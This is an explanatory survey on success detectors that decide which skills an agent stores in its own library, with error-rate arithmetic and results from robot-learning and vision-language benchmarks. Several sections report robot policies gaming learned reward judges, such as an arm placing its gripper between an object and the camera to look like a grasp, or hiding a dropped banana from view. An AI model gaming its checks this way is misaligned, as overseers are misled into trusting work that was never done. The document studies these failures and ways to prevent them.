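# Success detectors as gatekeepers for an agent's skill library

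## What does a success detector decide when an agent builds a skill library?

A skill library is a collection of skills that an artificial agent builds for itself and reuses. Once the agent has worked out how to open a drawer, for example, it can open one again without starting from nothing. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a video game or a language model that operates software. A skill may be a trained control policy (a function from what the agent observes to what it does next), a program or a page of written instructions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, has had a formal version of this idea since 1999. The "options" framework, introduced that year, described an extended action by the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows and the condition on which it stops. Libraries kept by language-model agents are much newer. *Dynamic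 Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on them, of which 103 date from 2026.

An agent that adds to its own skill library has to tell which of its attempts worked, usually with no person watching. A success detector is a model that takes in a record of an attempt and outputs a verdict on whether the attempt achieved its task. Robot learning has often used success classifiers, neural networks trained on examples to output the probability that an observation shows success. Language-model agents use critics, which are language models prompted to judge the attempt or to write tests for it. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach between these two, in which a model is trained to take in video and text and answer questions of the form "did the robot successfully do this?" A separate rule, the admission gate, uses the verdict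 to determine whether the agent stores the skill, and the simplest gate stores every skill that passes.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a language model controls a simulated kitchen robot by writing programs. The agent proposes the task of putting a moka pot on the stove. It writes a program that finds the pot in the camera image, grips it, lifts it, moves it over the burner and lets go. On the first run the robot fails to grip the pot because the program aimed at the centre instead of the handle, and the success detector returns a failure. The agent changes the target to the handle and runs the program again. The pot reaches the stove, the detector passes the attempt, and the agent saves the grasping routine with a short description. Weeks later, the agent looks up the routine and calls it for a task involving a saucepan. The moka pot comes from *When the World Is the Test Suite*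 (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar scene as a composite of what present robot systems do.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a system in which a team of language-model agents invents practice tasks before any human instruction arrives, preferring new tasks of medium difficulty. Other agents write the code, run it, and check both the individual steps and the final outcome. After a success, the system extracts self-contained functions from the working program, writes a description of each, and adds them to the library labelled "experimental". After a failure, it records a short lesson in a separate memory. The library stays fixed during testing. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered tabletop tasks, RATs succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for a single code-writing agent without the practice. Some of that gap may come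 from the larger team of agents. When the researchers gave only the library to the single agent, its success rate in a different simulator rose by 8.9 percentage points.

*SEAR* (2026) has a starker case of reuse. Without a library, one program lowered the robot's fingers onto the top of a banana and failed in all ten test attempts. With a skill reused from an earlier banana task, all ten succeeded. That skill finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it. It would have been just as easy to call a grasping routine that had never worked.

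### What the library holds

In a robot system, the stored skill is often a set of network weights. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026), the robot learns a separate expert policy for each task, freezes it, and stores it with a text description that a planner later uses to choose among the experts. Other systems keep all their skills in one policy. *Bootstrap Your Own Skills* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes BOSS, a system that starts with simple skills such as picking up a mug. A language model suggests what to try next, and the robot attempts the chain of skills. The system then adds the recorded trajectory (the sequence of observations and actions) to the policy's training data, with a reward of 1 for each completed skill. The language model also generates a name for the whole chain, which the system adds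 to its repertoire. The library entry for the chain consists of this name, some trajectories and a change to weights that every other skill shares, and deleting the name would not change those weights.

A language-model agent mostly stores skills as text, such as code, lessons in plain words, or packages that combine instructions with scripts. *SkillCraft* (2026) reduces such a library to four operations: saving, fetching, listing and running skills. According to Li, a skill differs from an ordinary software tool in that the agent itself proposes, checks and revises it. Robots run by language models now store code too, as RATs does, so it is more useful to divide skills into those stored as weights and those stored as text.

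A skill's form limits how it can be checked. A program can be tested before it enters the library. Policy weights can be checked only by running the policy and observing its behavior. A written lesson has no outcome of its own, so it is judged indirectly, by whether later tasks go better when an agent reads it.

### Reward, filter and gate

The same success detector can do several jobs. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four for models that judge robot videos: giving the reward in training, filtering training data, ranking policies, and triggering a retry. It adds that users typically treat the model's verdict as ground truth. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of verifying robot behaviour and also lists four uses, but storage in a library is not among them. For a skill library, it is important to distinguish the detector's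 use as a reward, a filter and a gate (deciding which skills are stored), because the same mistake does different damage in each.

When a detector supplies the reward, reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. An input wrongly scored as success raises the score as much as a real success does, so the agent can learn to exploit the detector's errors while leaving the task undone. Wan and colleagues conclude that one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make such a detector unusable. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random in both directions and found that wrongly given rewards hurt learning far more than wrongly withheld ones. *Game On* (2024), whose robot learner had a growing skill library, left language-model rewards out of its design because reinforcement-learning agents too easily exploited false detections.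 The propose, attempt and judge steps can also supply rewards without any decision about which skills to store. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024), one model proposes tasks on websites, an agent attempts them, and an evaluator's verdict is used directly as the training reward.

A filter scores recordings that already exist. Because the score didn't affect how they were made, its mistakes tend to average out over a large collection, though each false pass still trains the policy on a failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that robot datasets commonly take their success labels from the robot's own detector or from a scripted check, which leaves false successes among the good examples. False successes can be common even for an everyday task. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), a script that used shape and area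 to judge whether a sock was folded was wrong about 20% of the time in each direction.

A success detector makes fewer decisions when it controls which skills enter a library than it does in other uses, and each decision matters more. A library may hold only a few dozen skills, too few to dilute the effect of a bad one. The agent retrieves a skill by its description, trusts it, and may build further skills on top of it. According to Li and colleagues, a false acceptance ends one attempt early when the detector is used as a stopping signal, and training can amplify the error when the detector is used as a reward. In a library, the wrongly accepted skill stays and the agent reuses it.

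A gate is also more exposed to search than a filter is. Nobody trains the agent's weights against the detector's verdict, but after each failure the agent revises its program and tries again until one passes. This search is weak, and it stops at the first program the detector accepts, even if that program didn't do the task.

### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe a gate. Calculating them requires a ground truth, which is the outcome according to a measure the study treats as correct, such as human labels or hidden tests.

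- The true-positive rate *t* is the share of working skills that the gate admits.
- The false-positive rate *f* is the share of failed skills that it admits.
- Precision is the share of admitted skills that work. At the moment of admission it equals the library's purity.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, that is, of the detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

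Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate skills, of which 20 work and 80 do not. Three invented detectors judge them:

| Detector | *t* | *f* | Working, admitted | Working, rejected | Failed, admitted | Failed, rejected | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.35 | 19 | 1 | 28 | 52 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Even | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.80 | 50% |
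| Strict | 0.65 | 0.05 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 76 | 0.80 | 76% |

The even detector has the same error rates as the sock script, and half of the skills it admits to the library do not work. All three detectors have the same balanced accuracy, yet the strict one builds a library nearly twice as pure as the lenient one, so balanced accuracy cannot be used to predict how pure a library will be. It is still worth reporting, because a detector that rejected everything would score 0.80 on plain accuracy here but only 0.50, the level of chance, on balanced accuracy. Du and colleagues and Navasardyan and colleagues both use it for this reason.

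Purity depends on one more quantity, the share *p* of candidates that work before any judging:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half the candidates worked instead of a fifth, the same lenient detector's precision would rise from 40% to 73%. With the same detector, an agent that attempts hard tasks therefore adds a larger share of failures to its library than one that practises easy tasks. The task proposer in RATs favours tasks whose component skills have succeeded about half the time. Zhang and colleagues chose that rule to help learning, but it probably also keeps *p*, the share of candidates that work, from falling very low.

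Studies may differ in which outcome they call "positive". *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a detected failure as a positive, so its false positives are good attempts flagged as failures. In a skill library, these would be false rejections. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

When a detector wrongly rejects a working skill, the agent loses that skill but can often learn it again. With *p* at 0.2, the lenient detector needs about 5.3 candidates for each working skill it admits, and the strict one needs about 7.7. The strict detector needs roughly 50% more candidates, but it reduces the number of failed skills admitted per working skill from about 1.5 to 0.3. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much effort each one takes, which is small in a simulator and considerable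 on a real robot arm.

Retries, however, raise the chance that the detector accepts a skill that doesn't work. If *f* = 0.2 and the detector's errors are independent across tries, a skill that never works has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being accepted within five tries.

Some experimental evidence supports treating false positives and false negatives unequally. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) deliberately added errors to the success detector that told a robot's planner when a command was complete, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. Performance did not suffer at 10%. At the higher rates, false positives reduced it drastically, probably because the planner moved on before the robot had finished a command, while false negatives did moderate harm. The detector was guiding live attempts, so the result applies to skill libraries only by analogy. The paper also warns that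 its artificial errors were independent over time. A real detector that misses a success once may keep missing it, which can keep a good skill out of the library permanently.

An acceptance test can therefore be too strict, though removing it can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues report that removing the test from one robot system, RoboBridge, lowered its success rate from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. They also report that in a toy simulation of pushing, a very cautious statistical test admitted none of 256 policy updates, even with 20,000 check episodes per stage, while a test that compared old and new policies in matched pairs admitted 229 with no observed violations.

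A success detector judges a single attempt, so even a perfect one can't establish from one success that a skill is reliable. A routine that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, which is enough to enter a library that stores skills after their first success. Li and colleagues distinguish between robot systems' acceptance rules that assess the attempt just observed, using a model, a person or the simulator's internal state, and those that assess whether the skill is ready for reuse. Skill2Real, for instance, accepts an update only after 25 further runs from starting positions not used to develop it.

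### The signal and the judgement of the signal

A verdict combines an environment signal with a judgement, though descriptions of these systems often fail to distinguish the two. The environment signal is information about the outcome that comes from the world or the program itself, such as an inventory count, a sensor reading or a test result. The judgement is what a person, a rule or a model concludes from that signal. In the kitchen, the pot's coordinates are a signal, while deciding whether a pot tilted on the edge of the burner is "on the stove" requires a judgement.

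A success detector can fail because of either the information it receives or the rule it applies. A camera image may not show whether the gripper touched the handle, and then no judge can do well. Even with exact information from the simulator, a detector can be wrong if its rule is bad. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. In one case, a checker with full access to the simulator's state accepted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. In another analysis, 98 of one agent's 413 failed episodes were traced to success criteria that were missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

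Some apparent signals are themselves earlier judgements. In BOSS, the reward for a simple skill may come from an object detector's interpretation of a camera image. Li and colleagues give a worse example from battery disassembly. In one mode of operation, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the agent's own inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place. Checking the work against that inventory would not have revealed the errors, because the inventory contained the same false claims.

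Researchers classify Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, in different ways. Li's survey puts it among systems that verify skills by running them, but Li and colleagues put it among those that rely on a model's judgement, because a language model reads the game state and decides whether the task succeeded.

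## How did robot policies learn to fool their success classifiers?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. The training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A reward model (a network that assigns scores to behaviour) learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly on that model.

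The human judges could not judge depth well from a flat image, so a covered object looked to them like a grasped one. The reward model learned their mistake, and training made the policy cover objects more often. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate without changing the judges or the learning algorithm.

The policy learned to hide the object because doing so scored well, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely. "Fooling" is a loose word for this, since the policy had no model of the people watching it.

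### Training against a fixed classifier

A success classifier takes the person out of the loop. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the simplest way of using one, which they call the naive classifier:

1. A person collects images of the task and labels each one a success or a failure.
2. The classifier learns from these images to output the probability of success, written p(success | state).
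3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with log p(success | state) as the reward, while the classifier stays fixed.

The logarithm of the classifier's success probability is 0 at a probability of 1, about −0.69 at 0.5 and about −4.6 at 0.01. It often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so the policy gets a higher reward for partial progress.

Training constrains the classifier's output only for images like those in its training set. The robot in these experiments used colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, each made up of 21,168 numbers, and no practical collection of photographs covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible images. For images unlike those in the training set, the output could be anything. A test on held-out images won't reveal this gap, because those images come from the same collection. As reinforcement learning raises the classifier's score, it takes the robot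 to states outside that collection.

Suppose a classifier wrongly passes one failed state in a thousand, an error rate that would look excellent on any test set. A robot that explores for 25,000 steps will meet about 25 such states. If it reaches a real success by chance only once in 100,000 steps, almost everything that earns a high reward early in training is a false success, and training makes those states more frequent.

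A policy can exploit only false positives, because they earn the same reward as real successes. A low score for a real success can slow learning or keep the policy from learning a good way to do the task, but training doesn't push the policy toward that error. According to Singh and colleagues, the amount of exploitation depends strongly on the choice of negative examples, and only negatives covering the entire state space would rule it out in advance.

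Skill libraries face a further problem, because the classifier that supplied the reward is also the obvious choice for deciding which skills to admit. Suppose it passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures on held-out images, and half of the trained policies work. The precision formula then predicts that 95% of the admitted skills will work. But if the other policies failed by settling on states that the classifier wrongly passes, it will admit nearly all of them. With *f* at 1 instead of 0.05, precision drops to 49%. The error rate on held-out images is a poor guide to how often the classifier will pass failures that training has selected for their high scores.

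### Turning the policy's own states into negatives

One response is to put the states that the policy finds into the classifier's training set. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, built a method around this idea, known as VICE. It starts from examples of successful outcomes, with no need for demonstrations of how to reach them, and then runs a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
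2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples from these recordings, all of which count as negatives.
3. Update the policy using the new classifier as the source of reward.
4. Go back to the first step.

If the robot gets a high score by covering the object with its gripper, images of the covered object enter the training set as negatives in the next round. The classifier then gives them lower scores, and the trick stops working. In the long run, a state can keep a high score only if it resembles the success examples.

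For a state and an action, the classifier outputs *D* = *p* / (*p* + π), where *p* is the learned measure of success and π is the probability that the current policy gives to that action. The policy's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to log *p* − log π. The first term rewards likely success and the second rewards unpredictable actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

Fu and colleagues also made explicit something that the naive recipe leaves vague, namely when the success has to occur. Rewards add up over an episode, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. A policy that collects log *p* at each step is therefore maximising the probability of success at *every* step. That suits balancing on a unicycle, but for many tasks a single success is enough. The probability of at least one success from step *t* onwards is

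β*ₜ* = *pₜ* + (1 − *pₜ*) × E[β*ₜ₊₁*]

where *pₜ* is the probability of success at step *t* and E is the average over what may happen next. The choice affects exploitation. If *pₜ* is wrongly close to 1 at a single step, β*ₜ* is close to 1 whatever happens later, so one false positive settles the whole episode. Under the every-step rule the robot would have to reach the deceptive pose early and stay in it.

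Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze, and the policy gets an overhead view. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The fixed classifier was trained on equal numbers of success states and states visited by a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials, so lower is better. The last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

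| Task | Success required | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | at every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | at least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | at every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | at least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | at every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | at least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The difference between the two classifiers is small on Maze compared with the variation between trials, but large on Ant. With the fixed classifier and the at-least-once rule, the ant finished farther from the goal, on average, than it started.

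Exploitation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. As the last column shows, VICE also beat the true signal on Ant and Pusher, and a policy can't exploit a true signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping: VICE's reward rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal stays at 0 until the robot arrives. Shaping could explain some of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier too. The fixed classifier was also an easy baseline to beat, because its negatives came from a random policy, and a trained policy soon leaves the states that a random policy visits.

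### Asking about the highest score

VICE needed 10,000 success states for the Pusher task, and Singh and colleagues estimated that the original algorithm requires millions of steps of experience, which may be impractical on a real robot. In their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), the robot instead periodically shows a person one image from its recent experience and asks whether it is a success. RAQ then adds the labeled image to the training set and trains the classifier a little more.

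The important choice is which image to show. Singh and colleagues used the state with the highest predicted success since the last question. They found that a standard rule in active learning, asking about the case where the classifier is most uncertain (an output near 0.5), did not work very well.

Suppose a robot is putting a book on a shelf. In one image the book is halfway into a slot, and the classifier outputs 0.5. In another the gripper blocks the view of the slot, and the classifier outputs 0.98. The first image is more informative about where success begins, but the second earns a higher reward (−0.02 against −0.69), so the policy will learn to produce images like it. If that score is wrong, the error will ruin training, whereas uncertainty about half-inserted books does little harm. Asking a person about the highest-scoring images also helps early in training, when successes are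 rare. If the person answers yes, the classifier gains a new success example, and if the answer is no, a false positive is corrected.

RAQ alone uses almost none of the robot's experience, so Singh and colleagues combined it with VICE to make VICE-RAQ. Every state the robot has visited can then serve as a negative, and each "yes" from the person adds a positive. A "no" requires no action, because the state already counts as a negative. They also changed VICE so that it could reuse old experience from a replay buffer (a store of everything the robot has done) and learn from images of success that the person supplies without the corresponding actions.

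They then trained a real robot arm on three tasks, starting from 80 success images for each. The success rates come from 10 trials per task.

| Task | Questions asked | Robot time | Naive classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | about 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | about 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
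| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | about 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The naive classifier never produced a working policy. VICE and RAQ each failed completely on one task that the other could at least partly do, which suggests they fix different weaknesses. The person labelled 0.2% to 0.4% of the robot's steps.

With only ten trials, a perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 70%. A score of 0% doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting anything, because a policy that never finds any reward also scores 0%. In simulation, where each method had five runs per task, policies trained with the naive classifier failed to open a cabinet door in all runs but one, and so did policies trained with the true success signal. On that task, at least, the difficulty of finding any reward could explain the failure without exploitation. The real-robot table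 doesn't report results for a true signal, so we can't tell from it which explanation applies there.

Another comparison on the cloth task used no classifier. The reward was based on the distance between the gripper and a target position. The robot could measure this distance exactly, but the reward took no account of the cloth, so the gripper moved in a straight line to the target and the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

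### What the repairs cost

When the classifier keeps changing, behaviour that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now, and the policy has to unlearn it. In Singh and colleagues' simulated experiments, VICE and RAQ both varied a great deal between runs, solving a task with one random seed and failing it with another. VICE-RAQ was more consistent, at least towards the end of training.

VICE labels everything the policy does as a negative example. Early in training this is nearly always correct, because the robot nearly always fails. But as the policy improves, VICE also adds the robot's successes to the classifier's training set as negatives.

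Suppose a training batch contains 100 success examples labeled positive and 100 states from the policy labeled negative, but 80 of those policy states are now real successes. Images of success are then labeled positive 100 times out of 180, so the classifier's best output for them is about 0.56. Failures still get an output near 0, so the policy can learn from the difference. But the output is no longer the probability that the task succeeded. A gate that stored only skills scoring above 0.85 would reject everything, including policies that work every time. A classifier that worked well as an adversarial reward may therefore be useless for deciding what goes into a library unless it is retrained.

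Even when the policy succeeds, the classifier can still reduce its training loss by finding an irrelevant feature that separates the success examples from the policy's successes, such as the lighting on the day the examples were photographed. Xu and Denil made this argument in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2020) about generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's. VICE uses the same labelling rule, so the argument should apply to it too. In a simulated task of lifting a toy banana, Xu and Denil tracked how GAIL's classifier judged expert demonstrations that it had not trained on. The classifier memorised its training examples and continued to recognise them, but the share of the unseen demonstrations that it classed as successes fell as training went on.

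### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

To fix this, Xu and Denil treat the policy's states as unlabelled, an unknown mixture of successes and failures, rather than as negatives. They draw on positive-unlabelled learning, an existing branch of statistics that trains classifiers from known positives and unlabelled examples.

The trick is a subtraction. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. If the classifier treats the whole mixture as failures, it pays a penalty on the real failures, which is right, and another on the hidden successes, which is wrong. Nobody knows which states the hidden successes are. But they should resemble the known successes, so it is possible to estimate how large the wrongful penalty is and take it off:

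penalty for real failures = penalty for the whole mixture − η × penalty for known successes treated as failures

The classifier minimises this quantity plus the ordinary penalty for failing to recognise known successes. The true value of the left-hand side can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising its examples, so the algorithm corrects for this when the estimate falls too far.

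On the lifting task, the resulting classifier still recognised all the unseen expert demonstrations and rejected nearly all the failures, and the policy performed almost as well as the expert. On a harder task, stacking one block on another, the method beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible result.

The weak point is η, which should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil held it fixed and chose its value by trial and error. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier labelled everything a failure when η was too low and a success when it was too high, which brought back the false positives that VICE was meant to remove. Even with a good value, performance on the two arm tasks eventually levelled off and declined. How to choose η as training proceeds was still an open problem.

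The same paper has some of the clearest examples of a policy exploiting a learned judge with no person involved. The judge was a reward model trained on trajectories with known rewards. It gave graded scores, whereas a success classifier gives a probability of success. In the lifting task, the simulated arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, but the model still predicted a high reward. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. This closely resembles OpenAI's grasping example, except that the error arose in the network rather than in the people who trained it. A two-legged figure earned reward by holding a walking pose without moving.

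Xu and Denil also tried taking the lowest score from several separately trained models, a common precaution. This helped at first on the walking task, but the policy soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached. A second classifier, trained by the positive-unlabelled method to recognise states similar to those with known rewards, worked better. When a state looked unfamiliar, the system set the reward to zero.

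### Why fixed classifiers are still in use

These results date from 2017 to 2020, but researchers were still using fixed classifiers in 2024. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training real robots that offers a choice between a fixed binary classifier, VICE and a hand-written reward. The paper describes VICE as a defence against "adversarial" states that wrongly produce a high classifier output. Its experiments, however, used the fixed classifier for routing a cable into a clip and for moving an object between bins, and a hand-written reward for inserting a circuit-board component. The policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task.

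A successor, HIL-SERL, follows the same pattern and adds live corrections from a human operator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative images for each task, which took about five minutes. They collected more where the classifier produced false positives or false negatives. The classifier's accuracy was generally above 95%, and the policies reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt.

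In the most recent example, from September 2026, *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained one classifier for each of four insertion tasks, froze it, and gave a reward of 1 whenever its output exceeded 0.85. Each classifier learned from about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The negatives deliberately included hard negatives, which are failures that look like success, such as a part not fully inserted, a part seated unevenly, or a memory card touching the wrong slot. According to the paper, these examples reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. The final policies succeeded in at least 98% of trials on all four tasks.

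The studies don't isolate why a fixed classifier works here when it scored 0% on every real-robot task in 2019, but several differences probably contribute. The newer systems start from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from stored data that includes them, so the policy learns near real successes from the start and is less likely to wander. Training is often short, which leaves less time for the policy to find the classifier's errors. The hard negatives cover the near misses that a policy is most likely to produce on its way to the goal. In HIL-SERL and PAKT, an operator also watches the robot and takes over when it drifts into bad behaviour.

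That last difference matters most for an agent that builds its own library, because usually nobody is watching. The classifiers also need someone to produce hundreds of images of success before the robot can do the task. This is easy for a memory card but impossible for a task the agent has just invented, which is one reason for the interest in vision-language models, which can judge a new task from a description.

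Accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from missed successes, which have very different effects on training against the classifier. If HIL-SERL's evaluation images had the same mix as its training images, a classifier that labeled every image a failure would be 83% accurate. An accuracy of 95% would mean 60 errors in 1,200 images. If all 60 were false positives, *f* would be 6%. If all were missed successes, *f* would be 0 and the classifier would miss 30% of real successes.

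Errors also accumulate over an episode because the classifier judges every frame, so a low error rate per frame can become a high one per episode. Episodes in PAKT last 150 or 200 steps. With a false-positive rate of 1% per frame and independent errors, a failed 150-step episode has a 78% chance of at least one false reward (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The real figure would be lower, since errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

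*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by requiring an output above 0.95 in two consecutive frames. Under the same assumption of independence, that would cut the chance of a false reward from 78% to about 1.5%. It doesn't help when the error persists across frames, as it does when a policy has learned to hold a pose that fools the classifier.

EvoHIL also shows that a fixed classifier can fail even when the policy doesn't exploit it. A robot arm learned to push a piece of candy while the researchers changed the scene twice during training. They measured the balanced accuracy of two classifiers against the operator's confirmations of success. The fixed classifier fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that kept learning from the confirmations dropped after each change but recovered, and finished at about 96%. This was a single run, and the test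 frames came from the same store of labelled frames used for the updates, so 96% is probably too high. These limitations are less likely to explain the fixed classifier's drop.

Updating a classifier during training could easily make it worse, for instance if it were trained on its own incorrect labels. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by using a frame as a positive example only if a person confirms the success. If the classifier labels a frame a success and the operator doesn't confirm it, the robot still receives the reward, but the frame enters the training set as a negative. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores above 92% balanced accuracy on held-out frames, and it is phased in gradually so that the reward doesn't jump.

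The rule has the same cost as VICE. A real success that the operator fails to confirm becomes a negative example. Zhang and colleagues write the relation as

P(confirmed | image) = *q* × P(success | image)

where *q* is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If *q* is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores come out too low but still rank the images correctly. If the operator confirms less often in some scenes, or when tired, even the ranking can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias knowingly, because a false positive can end an episode early and corrupt what the policy learns from it.

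## How well do vision-language models judge whether a robot succeeded?

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text as input and outputs text. Because the question describes the task, one model could replace separate classifiers for each task, provided its answers are right often enough.

### One question for every task

Du and colleagues described this approach in 2023 and called it SuccessVQA. They fine-tuned Flamingo, an existing vision-language model, on recordings that people had labelled as successes or failures. They split each recording into eight-frame clips and trained the model to answer a yes-or-no question about each clip.

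A further rule is needed to turn these answers into a verdict on a whole episode. For a robot arm that inserted and removed gears, where the final state decides the outcome, an episode passed if the answer was "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. In a simulated house, where the goal could be a behaviour rather than an end state, an episode passed if the answer was "yes" for any clip, so a longer episode had more chances to pass by mistake.

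Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with detectors that other teams had designed for each setting. These were a single model for the simulated house and a separate classifier for each of the six gear tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the gear results averaged over the six tasks.

| Test | Specialised detector | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| House, new episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| House, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
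| House, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Gears, familiar conditions | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Gears, different camera | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Gears, extra objects in view | 87.6% | 88.8% |

The specialised gear classifiers scored higher than Flamingo under familiar conditions, although both methods' scores there are inflated because the test set included every training episode. When the camera moved to the other side of the basket, three of the six specialised classifiers fell almost to chance, while Flamingo lost about six points on average.

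Flamingo did much worse on new tasks, scoring 59.3% against roughly 88% for human labellers. An agent building its own skill library will mostly need judgments on new tasks. On videos of people doing everyday jobs, Flamingo scored 99% on the training videos and 62% on new ones. Without the extra training, it did no better than chance.

Du and colleagues also tried Flamingo as a filter. Policies trained to imitate only the gear demonstrations that Flamingo passed succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials. On a harder version of one task, a policy trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained on the specialised classifier's selection. The small difference in accuracy between the two detectors on that task hardly mattered for filtering. Du and colleagues called for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before using a detector as a reward.

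### Fourteen sources, thirteen detectors

Flamingo's training and test recordings came from the same few settings. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test detectors on recordings from many settings. It contains 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Many earlier benchmarks staged their failures or made them by editing successful recordings. In FailBench, three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, for example when a peg stopped just short of its hole. The outcome labels come from the original sources. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any attempt whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

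The test covered 13 detectors: six general-purpose models, two general robotics models and five models specialized for detecting robot failures. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

Scores varied widely across data sources. Gemma reached 0.95 on one source with staged errors. On contact-rich assembly, where a robot fits parts together on a standard task board, the detectors averaged 0.52 and none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of evidence a detector needs. A misplaced object is easy to see, but whether a peg is seated may show in only a few dozen pixels. They didn't label every attempt by the kind of evidence it required, though,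 and they suggest that the assembly task may also require knowledge of the particular board. The 0.60 maximum is also approximate because there were only 124 assembly attempts. In later runs on those attempts, Gemma scored 0.61 with the full image and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out everything except the relevant part.

If an agent uses such a detector to decide which skills to store, and a fifth of its candidate skills work, a detector that is wrong 23% of the time on both successes and failures will produce a library in which about 46% of the skills work. For assembly, with both error rates at 40%, the figure is 27%. Storing every candidate without checking would give 20%.

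These figures measure the detectors' error before any policy has learned to exploit them. FailBench's recordings come from human operators, scripts and policies that were not optimised against these detectors, unlike the policies trained against the naive classifiers.

### Why the specialists did worse

In FailBench, every model trained to spot robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues then compared each of these specialists with the model its developers had started from, using the same prompt and images.

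| Specialist | Starting model | Specialist's score | Starting model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
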